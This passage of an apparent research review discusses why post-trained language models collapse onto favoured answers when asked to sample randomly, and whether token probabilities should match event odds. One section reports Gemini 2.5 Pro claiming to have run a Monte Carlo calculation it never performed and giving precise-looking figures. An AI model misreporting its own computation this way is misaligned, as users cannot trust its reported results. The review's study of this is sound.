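The estimates of $\alpha$ come from HelpSteer, a collection in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models was used to measure familiarity, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for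 correctness gave estimates slightly below 0.5. Five base models also gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four collections. That evidence is weaker, because good answers may be more probable anyway, and in one collection the ratings came from GPT-4.

With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the exponent is 3.85, and a 60/40 split between one-token answers becomes 83/17. The estimate supports a much weaker effect for longer answers, because *Verbalized Sampling* fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a hundred-token answer is only about 1.03. The odds of an answer one standard deviation more familiar would still be multiplied by nearly 6, a marked tilt but not a collapse.

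Matching for correctness doesn't control for other differences, such as clarity, that may correlate with familiarity. The mechanism also can't change a perfectly even split, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to any power. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each side of the coin about 50%, so a preference for familiar text can hardly explain why the post-trained model favoured heads by 88 to 1.

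The training procedure is another cause. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of options, the paper proves that GRPO without a KL penalty ends with all the probability on one option, even if several are equally correct. An option that gains an early lead comes up more often, so training reinforces it more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to maximising expected reward, which it says the KL penalty only counteracts.

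GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which can add a smaller bias. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show this in *Sample What You Say* for a reward designed to make a model match a stated distribution. With 64 answers per group, the subtraction moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance, far too little to explain the observed collapse.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives

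Many accounts of collapse start from the direction of the KL divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SFT minimises the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ from the target *p* to the model *q*, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. If the target gives two answers 50% each and the model gives only one of them, the forward divergence is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to the other answer. The reverse divergence is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Researchers therefore call the forward version mass-covering and the reverse version mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can't simply switch to the forward divergence, because that requires samples from the target, which are computationally intractable to draw.

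GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this account is misleading. Either divergence is zero only when model and target agree, so a sufficiently flexible model that fully minimised either one would reproduce the target. But the target itself, $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, is already concentrated. They also find that putting a forward KL penalty in the reward objective doesn't guarantee coverage, because the penalty changes the target too. The 60/40 example supports them, because the 99.6% figure is the exact optimum and contains no mode-seeking error. The direction of the divergence can still matter when a model can't represent the target or training stops early.

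### Which stage does the damage

*Verbalized Sampling* cites a 2022 post by janus as an early report of mode collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even as accuracy improves. Researchers have since compared each stage of training in models whose developers publish every intermediate version.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

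| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and lost very little diversity, although its developers used no KL penalty. The biggest drop came in SFT, even though its cross-entropy loss is mass-covering. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from a wider range of sources. Cross-entropy trains a model to match its examples, so if they vary little, the model's outputs will too. Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore the diversity.

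A model can lose diversity without losing calibration. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the decline in diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. That helps a user who wants working code, but someone simulating a class of beginners needs the wrong answers too.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured sampling calibration itself, in the older OLMo-2. The average distance between the model's samples and the stated distributions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. More training alone doesn't explain this rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mainly on code, had a distance of 0.168, against 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. The researchers also added different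 fractions of the instruction-tuning weight changes to the base model, and the distance grew with the fraction. A Mistral model whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF also sampled much worse than its base, so preference training can't be the only cause.

The rate of confident errors follows the same order. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked it through the stages of Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. After RLVR the rate was 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO.

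Comparisons that hold the data fixed show that the training objective matters too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. SFT gave a calibration error of 0.034, and the other two did worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO gained more accuracy than SFT but stayed overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related Mistral models and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. Together, the experiments suggest that SFT preserves calibration when its examples match the frequencies the task requires, and that training on narrow examples or on rewards can destroy it.

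Instruction-tuned models can also vary more than people do. Skobelev and colleagues compared solutions to programming problems from four such models, including two from the Qwen 3.5 family of 2026, with human solutions. The models' collision rates, measured by the structural similarity of programs, ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human rate, where a lower rate means more variety.

Outsiders can't repeat these stage-by-stage comparisons on the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because the companies don't publish the base versions. They can still test the finished models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a set that included Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, and still found near-universal collapse on some random choices.

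## The argument for calibrated token probabilities in tasks that need a random choice

A model that answers "heads" every time someone asks it to toss a coin never gives an invalid answer. The argument that it still behaves wrongly runs as follows:

1. Some tasks call for a random choice with given odds.
2. When a language model makes that choice, it draws the answer from its token probabilities.
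3. Over many runs, each outcome therefore comes up as often as its token probability dictates, whatever odds the task called for.
4. So in these tasks the token probabilities should match the odds. If they don't, the model behaves wrongly even when every single output is acceptable.

Lovering and colleagues adopt the conclusion as a norm that a model's next-token probabilities should agree with any probability the text states or implies. They concede that one user may never notice a violation, because a calibrated model could also produce any single outcome that has nonzero probability. The damage builds up over many users or repeated use, for instance when a model sends everyone to the same restaurant.

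An outcome's probability again has to include every way of wording it, and it may depend on more than one token. The actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so sampling that token doesn't choose between them.

### Which tasks need randomness

Most decisions don't need a random choice. In Höltgen's umbrella example, with a 30% chance of rain every day, always carrying the umbrella gives an average loss of 0.70 a day and never carrying it gives 0.90. Carrying it on a random 30% of days gives 0.84, which is worse than always carrying it. The expected loss of a random mixture is an average of the expected losses of its options, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. An agent that wants the best average result can therefore do equally well without randomness, as long as the world doesn't react to its habits. A model that settles on one answer is no problem for such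 an agent, provided that answer is the best one.

This rules out a general demand that agents act randomly whenever they are uncertain. The argument needs tasks in which the randomness itself does some work, and an opponent who can learn the agent's habits creates one. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a study from Google DeepMind, describe an agent that patrols four servers and can inspect only one at each request. An attacker watches long enough to learn how often the agent inspects each server, then attacks one. If the agent inspects server *i* with probability $p_i$, an attack on it succeeds with probability $1 - p_i$. The attacker therefore chooses the server with the fewest inspections and succeeds with probability

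$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

When a patrol divides its inspections among four sites, the least-inspected site gets at most a quarter of them. An attacker who always targets that site therefore succeeds at least 75% of the time, and only uniform inspection keeps the rate that low.

The researchers explained the threat in the prompt, told each model to select every server with equal probability, and made 1,024 separate calls. The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates are almost as bad as the 100% for an agent that always inspects the same server. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of the calls and server B in almost all the rest, so it rarely inspected A or D. Yet no single inspection was a mistake, because the agent had to inspect a server and all four were equally good choices.

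The loss depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker picks a server at random, every patrol does equally well, because the four inspection probabilities add up to one and so the attacker succeeds 75% of the time on average.

The same problem arises in exam writing, with students in place of the attacker. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had six models each write a thousand medical multiple-choice questions and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. A student who knew this could answer C to every question and get more than half of them right.

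The argument for random choice in simulation doesn't depend on having an opponent. When a model simulates a coin toss, its answer represents a chance event, and the user wants each result to come up at the right frequency. The umbrella calculation doesn't apply here, because a coin has no goal.

### Marbles, trees and intervals

Lovering and colleagues tested whether models meet their norm in a study first posted in October 2024 and revised in 2025. They used three sets of prompts. The first has 165,000 marble draws like the one described earlier, with varying numbers and colours. The second has 33,600 short stories that use the same arithmetic. In one, lightning strikes a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, all about equally tall, and the model has to name the species of the tree that was struck. The third has 4,500 problems in which the model picks a whole number from an interval, such as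 2 to 4, where every number is equally likely.

They took three measurements. Probability mass is the total probability that a model gives to the valid options, and shows whether it has understood the task. Relative entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the correct one, so a negative value means the model's distribution is too concentrated. The calibration score is a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. With two options whose probabilities add up to one, the score is about 1.41 times the total variation distance.

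The researchers compared twelve instruction-tuned models with rules that need no model. The table shows some of the scores, where lower is better.

| | Marbles | Stories | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: 70% on the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 | – |
| Rule: 100% on the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 | – |
| Rule: 100% on the first option | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
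| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The rule in the top row gives 70% to whichever option has the larger number and 30% to the other, whether the numbers are 98 and 99 or 17 and 99. It beat all twelve models on the marbles and the stories. On the stories, no model beat the cruder rule that gives 100% to the option with the larger number. The GPT models' scores on the stories may partly reflect wording, because these models gave substantial probability to continuations other than the two options.

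The 70/30 rule ignores the size of the numbers, so it can beat the models only if their errors are very large. The entropies show that these errors come from distributions that are too concentrated. The correct distributions for the marbles have an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and GPT-4o's average was 0.61 bits lower. In an extreme case, when the bag held just one more red marble than blue, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7% instead of 50.2%. The 70/30 rule is seldom exactly right, but its errors are never that large.

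Instruction tuning made the models put more of their probability on the possible answers, but spread it too narrowly among them. Base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two marble colours, while their tuned versions put 54% to 100% there. Tuning also cut the entropy on these problems by half a bit on average.

Details irrelevant to a blind draw also changed the odds. When a prompt listed purple first, GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including the half with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to favour the colour with more marbles. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour whichever colour came second. In base models, errors also tended to be larger when the two numbers differed more in how often they occur in ordinary text. If a simulator had such biases, the results of its lotteries would depend on the order in which someone typed the entries.

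### Do newer models do better?

All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. The models that have replaced them are much stronger at other tasks but still don't sample reliably.

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard probability distributions, with a thousand independent calls for each. Ten models failed on all 15, and the other passed on one. A test with a thousand draws is strict enough to fail a coin that lands heads 66% of the time when it should land heads 70% of the time. But many of the errors were much larger. In one task, six models had to invent people whose heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the actual standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Llama 3.3 also gave 96% of its people green coats, although the prompt called for seven colours in equal shares.

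A more lenient test gave similar results. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems that ask for one random outcome, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection or the output of a short program that uses random numbers. The researchers drew 100 answers to each problem and counted a failure only if a correct sampler's answers would be that far from the true distribution less than once in 10,000 attempts. A correct sampler passed on every problem. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed on 32.6%, GPT-5.4 on 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7%. With only two draws per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 97.8%, so a test that small would miss almost all of its failures.

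Gu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models for a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, and a number from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with 1,024 independent draws per distribution. They compared the observed frequencies with the correct ones using goodness-of-fit tests, which give a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate at least as much. The largest of the twelve p-values was about $2 \times 10^{-42}$. Like Lovering and colleagues, they also found that choices depended on word order. Given the moves left, right, up, down and fire, the tested model tended to choose "up", but when "up" and "down" were listed first, it tended to choose "left" and "right".

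For two open models and their base versions, they read the probabilities of the ten digits directly, with written reasoning switched off. The distances in the last column are calculated from those probabilities.

| Model | Likeliest digit | Total variation distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6% | 0.11 |
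| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.65 |

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison. It measured entire distributions over numbers for 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and the tuned model's distribution was less uniform in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42.

The most recent evidence is from autumn 2026. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) called each of several models 200 times, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5, and reports that their picks of six numbers out of 49 were concentrated.

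Some models, however, already have suitable probabilities for some requests. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, most models chose the digits of a random four-digit PIN almost uniformly. Several also chose heads and tails nearly equally often when the prompt was in one language, but heavily favored one side when it was in another. A good result on one request, or in one language, therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

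### Why temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities less concentrated, but it did not fix the problem. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 with a range of truncation settings, and every combination failed their tests. Temperatures up to 10 also failed, and the models often garbled the format of their answers.

Temperature changes the gaps between token scores but never their order. Arabi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. No temperature can bring that below 50%, because heads has the higher score. Even when they used the right answers to choose the best temperature for each test distribution, this removed only 19% of the error across the distributions.

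When the order is right, the gap can still be too wide. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports gaps of more than 14 between GPT-4o's top two scores on some tasks. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split, the temperature *T* has to satisfy

$$e^{14/T} = \frac{70}{30}, \qquad T = \frac{14}{\ln(7/3)} \approx 16.5$$

OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2. A temperature that suited this prompt would also be wrong for others, since each prompt has its own gap and target.

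Raising the temperature does help a model whose probabilities are already roughly right. Abaskohi and colleagues found that Nemotron 3 Super passed 5% of their text and code problems at a temperature of 0.1 and nearly 40% at 1.2. For OLMo 3 7B, a higher temperature increased variety but also produced more values far outside the plausible range.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

In simple tasks, models can often describe distributions that they can't sample from, so ignorance of the odds isn't the main problem. Toney-Wails and Wails found the same gap for coins and dice, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows that the stated odds even influence the draws. When asked to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the figures, it switched to B. When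 told to split its answers evenly between the first and last of five options, it correctly avoided the middle three but chose the first every time. GPT-4o evidently used the stated odds to work out which answers were allowed and which was most likely, and then gave the same answer each time.

The gap makes sense because the two tasks require different token probabilities. To describe the odds correctly, the model has to produce a particular text, such as "A: 70%". It should be nearly certain of each token, and training that rewards one best answer encourages this. To make a correct draw, the model has to give "A" a probability of 70% and "B" a probability of 30% at the same position in the text. That means turning the odds it can describe into its own token probabilities, which a reward for a single right answer never requires.

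Reasoning before the draw doesn't close the gap, because the model also has to make a random choice within its reasoning. Gu and colleagues reproduce a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about a random digit. The model correctly gives each digit a probability of one in ten, then invents a random number generator that produces a 3. Its final answer was 8. In tests by Abaskohi and colleagues, reasoning raised four models' pass rates at 100 draws by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

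Models' ability to describe a distribution is also limited. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time for five of six types. But when it listed probabilities for the individual outcomes of less familiar distributions, its lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the truth, which made them as inaccurate as its draws. GPT-4o accurately described short lists of options with simple percentages, but a researcher can't assume the same accuracy for a smaller model or a harder distribution.

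### Can the agent call a random number generator?

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* points out that the software that draws each token already supplies the randomness, so the network only has to supply the right probabilities. This partly answers the objection that language models don't need to make random choices because any computer can generate random numbers easily. But it is no reason to avoid a random number generator if one does the job better. The argument for calibrated token probabilities also doesn't apply to an agent that calls a generator, since its choice no longer depends on the probabilities of "heads" and "tails".

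Gu and colleagues tested the alternative in three ways. The most successful was to put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and ask the model to convert it into a sample. In one example, Qwen3-32B was given 0.639 and asked to choose one of seven colours. It multiplied the number by 7, dropped the decimals to get 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple. This arithmetic has one right answer, so concentrated probabilities help. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the Gaussian distribution.

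The researchers also gave models the code of a random number generator and a seed, the starting number that determines its output, and had them work through the steps in writing. Qwen3-8B reproduced the generator's digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. The models did poorly with a generator for the Gaussian distribution, which involves multiplying very large numbers. Each draw also requires a long calculation and a new seed. When the models chose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

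In the third test, Gemini models could write and run Python code. They called the standard random function, as a programmer would, but did not set a seed, and the results were the same from run to run. The researchers suspect that the environment started every run from the same fixed seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the necessary line. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had also found that coding tools improved sampling, though not enough to simulate human behaviour convincingly.

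The objection therefore succeeds for the patrol. The options and their odds are known in advance, so a developer who connects the agent to a properly seeded random number generator does not need calibrated token probabilities for the four servers. The same is true of the exam and of any coin that the prompt describes explicitly.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that many requests don't have this form. If a user says "tell me a random city", the odds are implicit and nobody can list the valid answers beforehand, so there is nothing to pass to a generator. Cities are not the best example, since a program could draw from a geographical database. The model could also write a long list of cities for a generator to choose from, but its token probabilities would determine which cities it listed.

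The reply is much stronger for simulations in free text. When a model describes what happens after someone opens a door in an invented house, one sentence may settle who is in the room, what mood they are in and whether it is raining outside. Each of these could have been different, but no one has marked them as random choices or listed the alternatives. A random number generator can be used only for choices that someone has specified, so token probabilities settle the rest.

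In such cases the right odds are often unclear. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of random baby names, where a user might want all names to be equally likely or might want common names to come up more often. Some odds are wrong whichever the user wants. Llama 2 produced "Aurora" about 100 times as often as it occurs among real names, and Google's Gemma gave a 40% probability to "Anya", a name that didn't appear in the researchers' sample of real ones.

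## The argument against taking token probabilities as probabilities of events

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want its best answer rather than a random one. Wagner and Abend argue that this changes what its token probabilities mean. They think nobody should read those probabilities as the chances of events, and that anyone who wants the chances should have the model write them out.

### Estimating and predicting

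The argument starts from the statistical distinction between estimating a distribution, which means learning how often each outcome occurs, and predicting, which means naming a single outcome. A predictor may work from an estimate, but it also needs a rule for choosing an outcome. Always choosing the most likely one produces the fewest errors.

Suppose writers continue the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 80% of the time. A model that estimates text should give "are" a probability of 80%. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the correct answer is "are", so the model should give it a probability close to 100%. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 study by Hu and Levy for expecting both prompts to produce the same probabilities.

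Post-training moves a model from estimating a distribution over responses towards predicting the best one. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of helpful responses to instructions, and reinforcement learning rewards single responses rather than distributions. An instruction is therefore a request for the best response, and a model that has learned to give it will put nearly all its probability on one answer.

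Wagner and Abend apply this to a question about when Mark Bils was born. One model answers "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. Suppose the date has a 40% chance of being right and no other date is more likely. Both models should give this date 100% of the time, and the hedge should convey the 40%. Wagner and Abend call it a category error to expect the two figures to agree.

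Proponents of this argument count the many reports of overconfidence after instruction tuning as evidence for their account. GPT-4o's near-certainty about red in the marble test fits the account, since red was slightly more likely. But GPT-4o mini favoured purple whenever the prompt listed it first, while a good predictor would have named the more common colour. The account also can't explain a preference for heads with a fair coin, since any mixture of guesses is right half the time. Narrow training examples and the other causes of collapse have to explain those two cases.

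### Two conditions for a match

Token probabilities can still equal the probabilities of events. Wagner and Abend consider a writer who has to name the result of a toss without having seen it, and give two conditions that together guarantee a match. The first is correct belief: the probability that the writer has in mind is the true one. The second is faithful reporting: the writer picks a result at random with exactly that probability. If writers use different methods *f* of choosing, then

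$$P(\text{writes } y) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(f \text{ picks } y)$$

Suppose all writers know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A third of them name a side at random with those odds, and the rest always name the more likely side. "Heads" will then appear in the text with probability $\tfrac13 \times 0.6 + \tfrac23 \times 1$, or about 87%, even though every writer's belief is correct.

The premise that the best response puts all its probability on the likeliest outcome holds when each answer is scored separately for being right, but a user judges a simulation by the frequencies over many runs. A model told to simulate a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should therefore say "heads" in 60% of runs, not in all of them. Wagner and Abend come close to granting this when they class story generation as an estimation task, in which continuations should appear as often as they do in human writing.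 Their charge of a category error is convincing against reading a chatbot's token probabilities as confidence in its answers, but it doesn't apply to the demand for sampling calibration.

The same limit applies to Wagner and Abend's flat Earth example. One model answers the question of the Earth's shape by drawing from survey shares: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. Another always replies that most people believe the Earth is round and that a minority believes it is flat despite the evidence. Wagner and Abend prefer the second because the first would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat, and no single user would learn that opinions differ. This is a fair criticism of an assistant, but the second model would be useless in a simulated survey, since a thousand respondents would all give the same summary and none would say they believe the Earth is flat. With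 the first model, the researcher sees the whole set of answers and can therefore see how opinions differ.

### Why a reported distribution can be truthful

Wagner and Abend's alternative is the reported distribution, which they call second-order prediction. Asked for the probabilities of the biased coin, the most accurate answer a model can write is "heads 60%, tails 40%". Accuracy and honesty about the odds now require the same output. A suitable score can enforce this. If a model reports a probability *q* for heads and pays the squared error, its expected loss is

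$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$$

This is 0.40 when *q* is 100% and reaches its minimum of 0.24 at 60%. The report also refers to the event itself, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to say "heads".

The conference version of *Position: Express Your Doubts* (2026) calls reported probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", while the May 2026 preprint calls them *a* sound method and makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. The weaker claim fits the analysis better, since the paper also says that ordinary text prediction gives the right odds when the training text consists of faithful reports of observed outcomes.

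The incentive to report truthfully is also limited, because developers can reward true answers only about variables they can observe, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. They can score a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but not the probability that a stranger is waiting behind the door of an invented house, because there is no outcome to score it against.

Wagner and Abend concede that current models don't necessarily report probabilities well, citing evidence that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though a 2023 comparison by Tian and colleagues found them better calibrated than token-based ones. They attribute the poor calibration to a lack of knowledge or reasoning that ordinary post-training can fix, whereas they think removing a tilt towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require changing the data or the loss. But post-training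 also changes the data and the loss, so the two problems differ less than this contrast suggests.

### Invented numbers

A model can also make up a probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can compute a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. They invented families of proteins, gave the model the exact statistical rules linking each protein to experimental results, and asked how likely each protein was after certain results. No formula gives the answer to the harder problems, so people usually estimate it with a Monte Carlo calculation, which simulates many random cases and averages the results.

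On one such problem, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro identified Monte Carlo as the method required, but it could not run code. The summary of its reasoning still describes drawing samples and averaging them, and its answer gave precise-looking figures.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
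| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The second column of figures has a total variation distance of 0.59 from the correct posterior. A user who saw only the answer couldn't tell that the model had never done the calculation behind its 85% for Somatoplexin. When forbidden to simulate, the model stopped pretending to have done so, but it plugged in averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. That error would be worse than it looks in a simulation, because an outcome with a probability of zero never happens, however many rollouts the user runs.

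With a working Python environment, the same model wrote a correct Monte Carlo program and came within 0.02 of the right distribution. Its results were also close to correct over the whole set of hard problems. Not all models invent calculations when they cannot run code. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, noticed that it could not and made a rough approximation by hand. On an easier problem with an exact formula, it gave the most likely protein a probability of 64.3% when it had to answer at once and the correct 96.7% when it could reason first. The accuracy of a reported probability therefore depends on the computation behind it, and someone who relies on that probability needs to know whether the model did any computation.

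The probabilities a model reports can also contradict each other. Under the rules of probability, for example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about sets of related events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in a set in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of sets and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A program that opens a new chat whenever it needs the probability of the next event uses the setup that produced more contradictions.

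### What a list of probabilities leaves out

Wagner and Abend also concede that a written list limits how fine and how structured a distribution can be, and that for long outputs such as stories the list quickly becomes too long to write. This matters more for simulation than their previous concession. If one paragraph settles ten yes-or-no questions, the list needs $2^{10}$, or 1,024, entries. With a hundred such questions, it needs about $10^{30}$.

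They suggest that the model first reason about a general attribute, such as a story's topic or narrator, and then write text to fit. A model can also reason by setting up an explicit statistical model, such as a Bayesian network, which breaks a large distribution into small pieces by stating which variables depend on which. Either approach shortens the list because it no longer has to include every combination. But once the attribute is fixed, the model still writes the story token by token, and its token probabilities determine every detail the attribute leaves open.

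A simulation also needs outcomes, and a model that writes "heads 60%, tails 40%" hasn't produced one. A program can draw one from those figures, but, as with a random number generator, only where somebody has decided to ask for one. The extra work depends on how often the simulation needs a draw.

### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

A separate objection is that calibration itself is harmful because it forces a model to hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a theorem to this effect in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a certain woman ate for lunch last Tuesday.

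Calibration here means agreement with human text, measured on pieces of information instead of tokens. Among the statements that a model produces with a probability of *z*, the average frequency in natural text must also be *z*. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

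Suppose the training text consists of 1,000 documents with one true fact each, and 200 of those facts appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of new documents will contain facts that are missing from the training text. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would not be calibrated, because it would put all its probability on facts that make up only about 80% of new documents. A calibrated model has to put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that are not in the training text. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

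The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as possible falsehoods come to outnumber facts. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that no statement missing from it is much more likely to be true than the others. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that the training text repeats many times. Kalai and Vempala note that titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so no statistical law requires a model to invent titles.

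*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". It also corrects a common reading of the result by pointing out that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program never hallucinates if it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know", but such a program is badly calibrated as a model of text.

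They blame the hallucinations that survive post-training on exams. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help. They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability *c* of being right then earns

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

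on average, which is positive only if *c* is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Wagner and Abend reply that the original theorem applies the wrong standard to answering questions, because a model meant to be accurate need not state facts as often as people write them down. If they are right, the theorem describes a drawback of using a text estimator as an assistant, which an assistant can avoid by giving up calibration to text. This creates a conflict for a model that serves as both assistant and simulator.

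Making up plausible details is much less of a problem for a simulator. A user who asks for a simulated town wants invented details, such as a resident having eaten a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and a model that refused to mention any lunch it hadn't read about couldn't provide them. Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction from their complaint about confident falsehoods. The theorem is also only about how well a model matches human text, so a model can simulate a coin toss with the right odds and still say "I don't know" when someone asks for a stranger's birthday.

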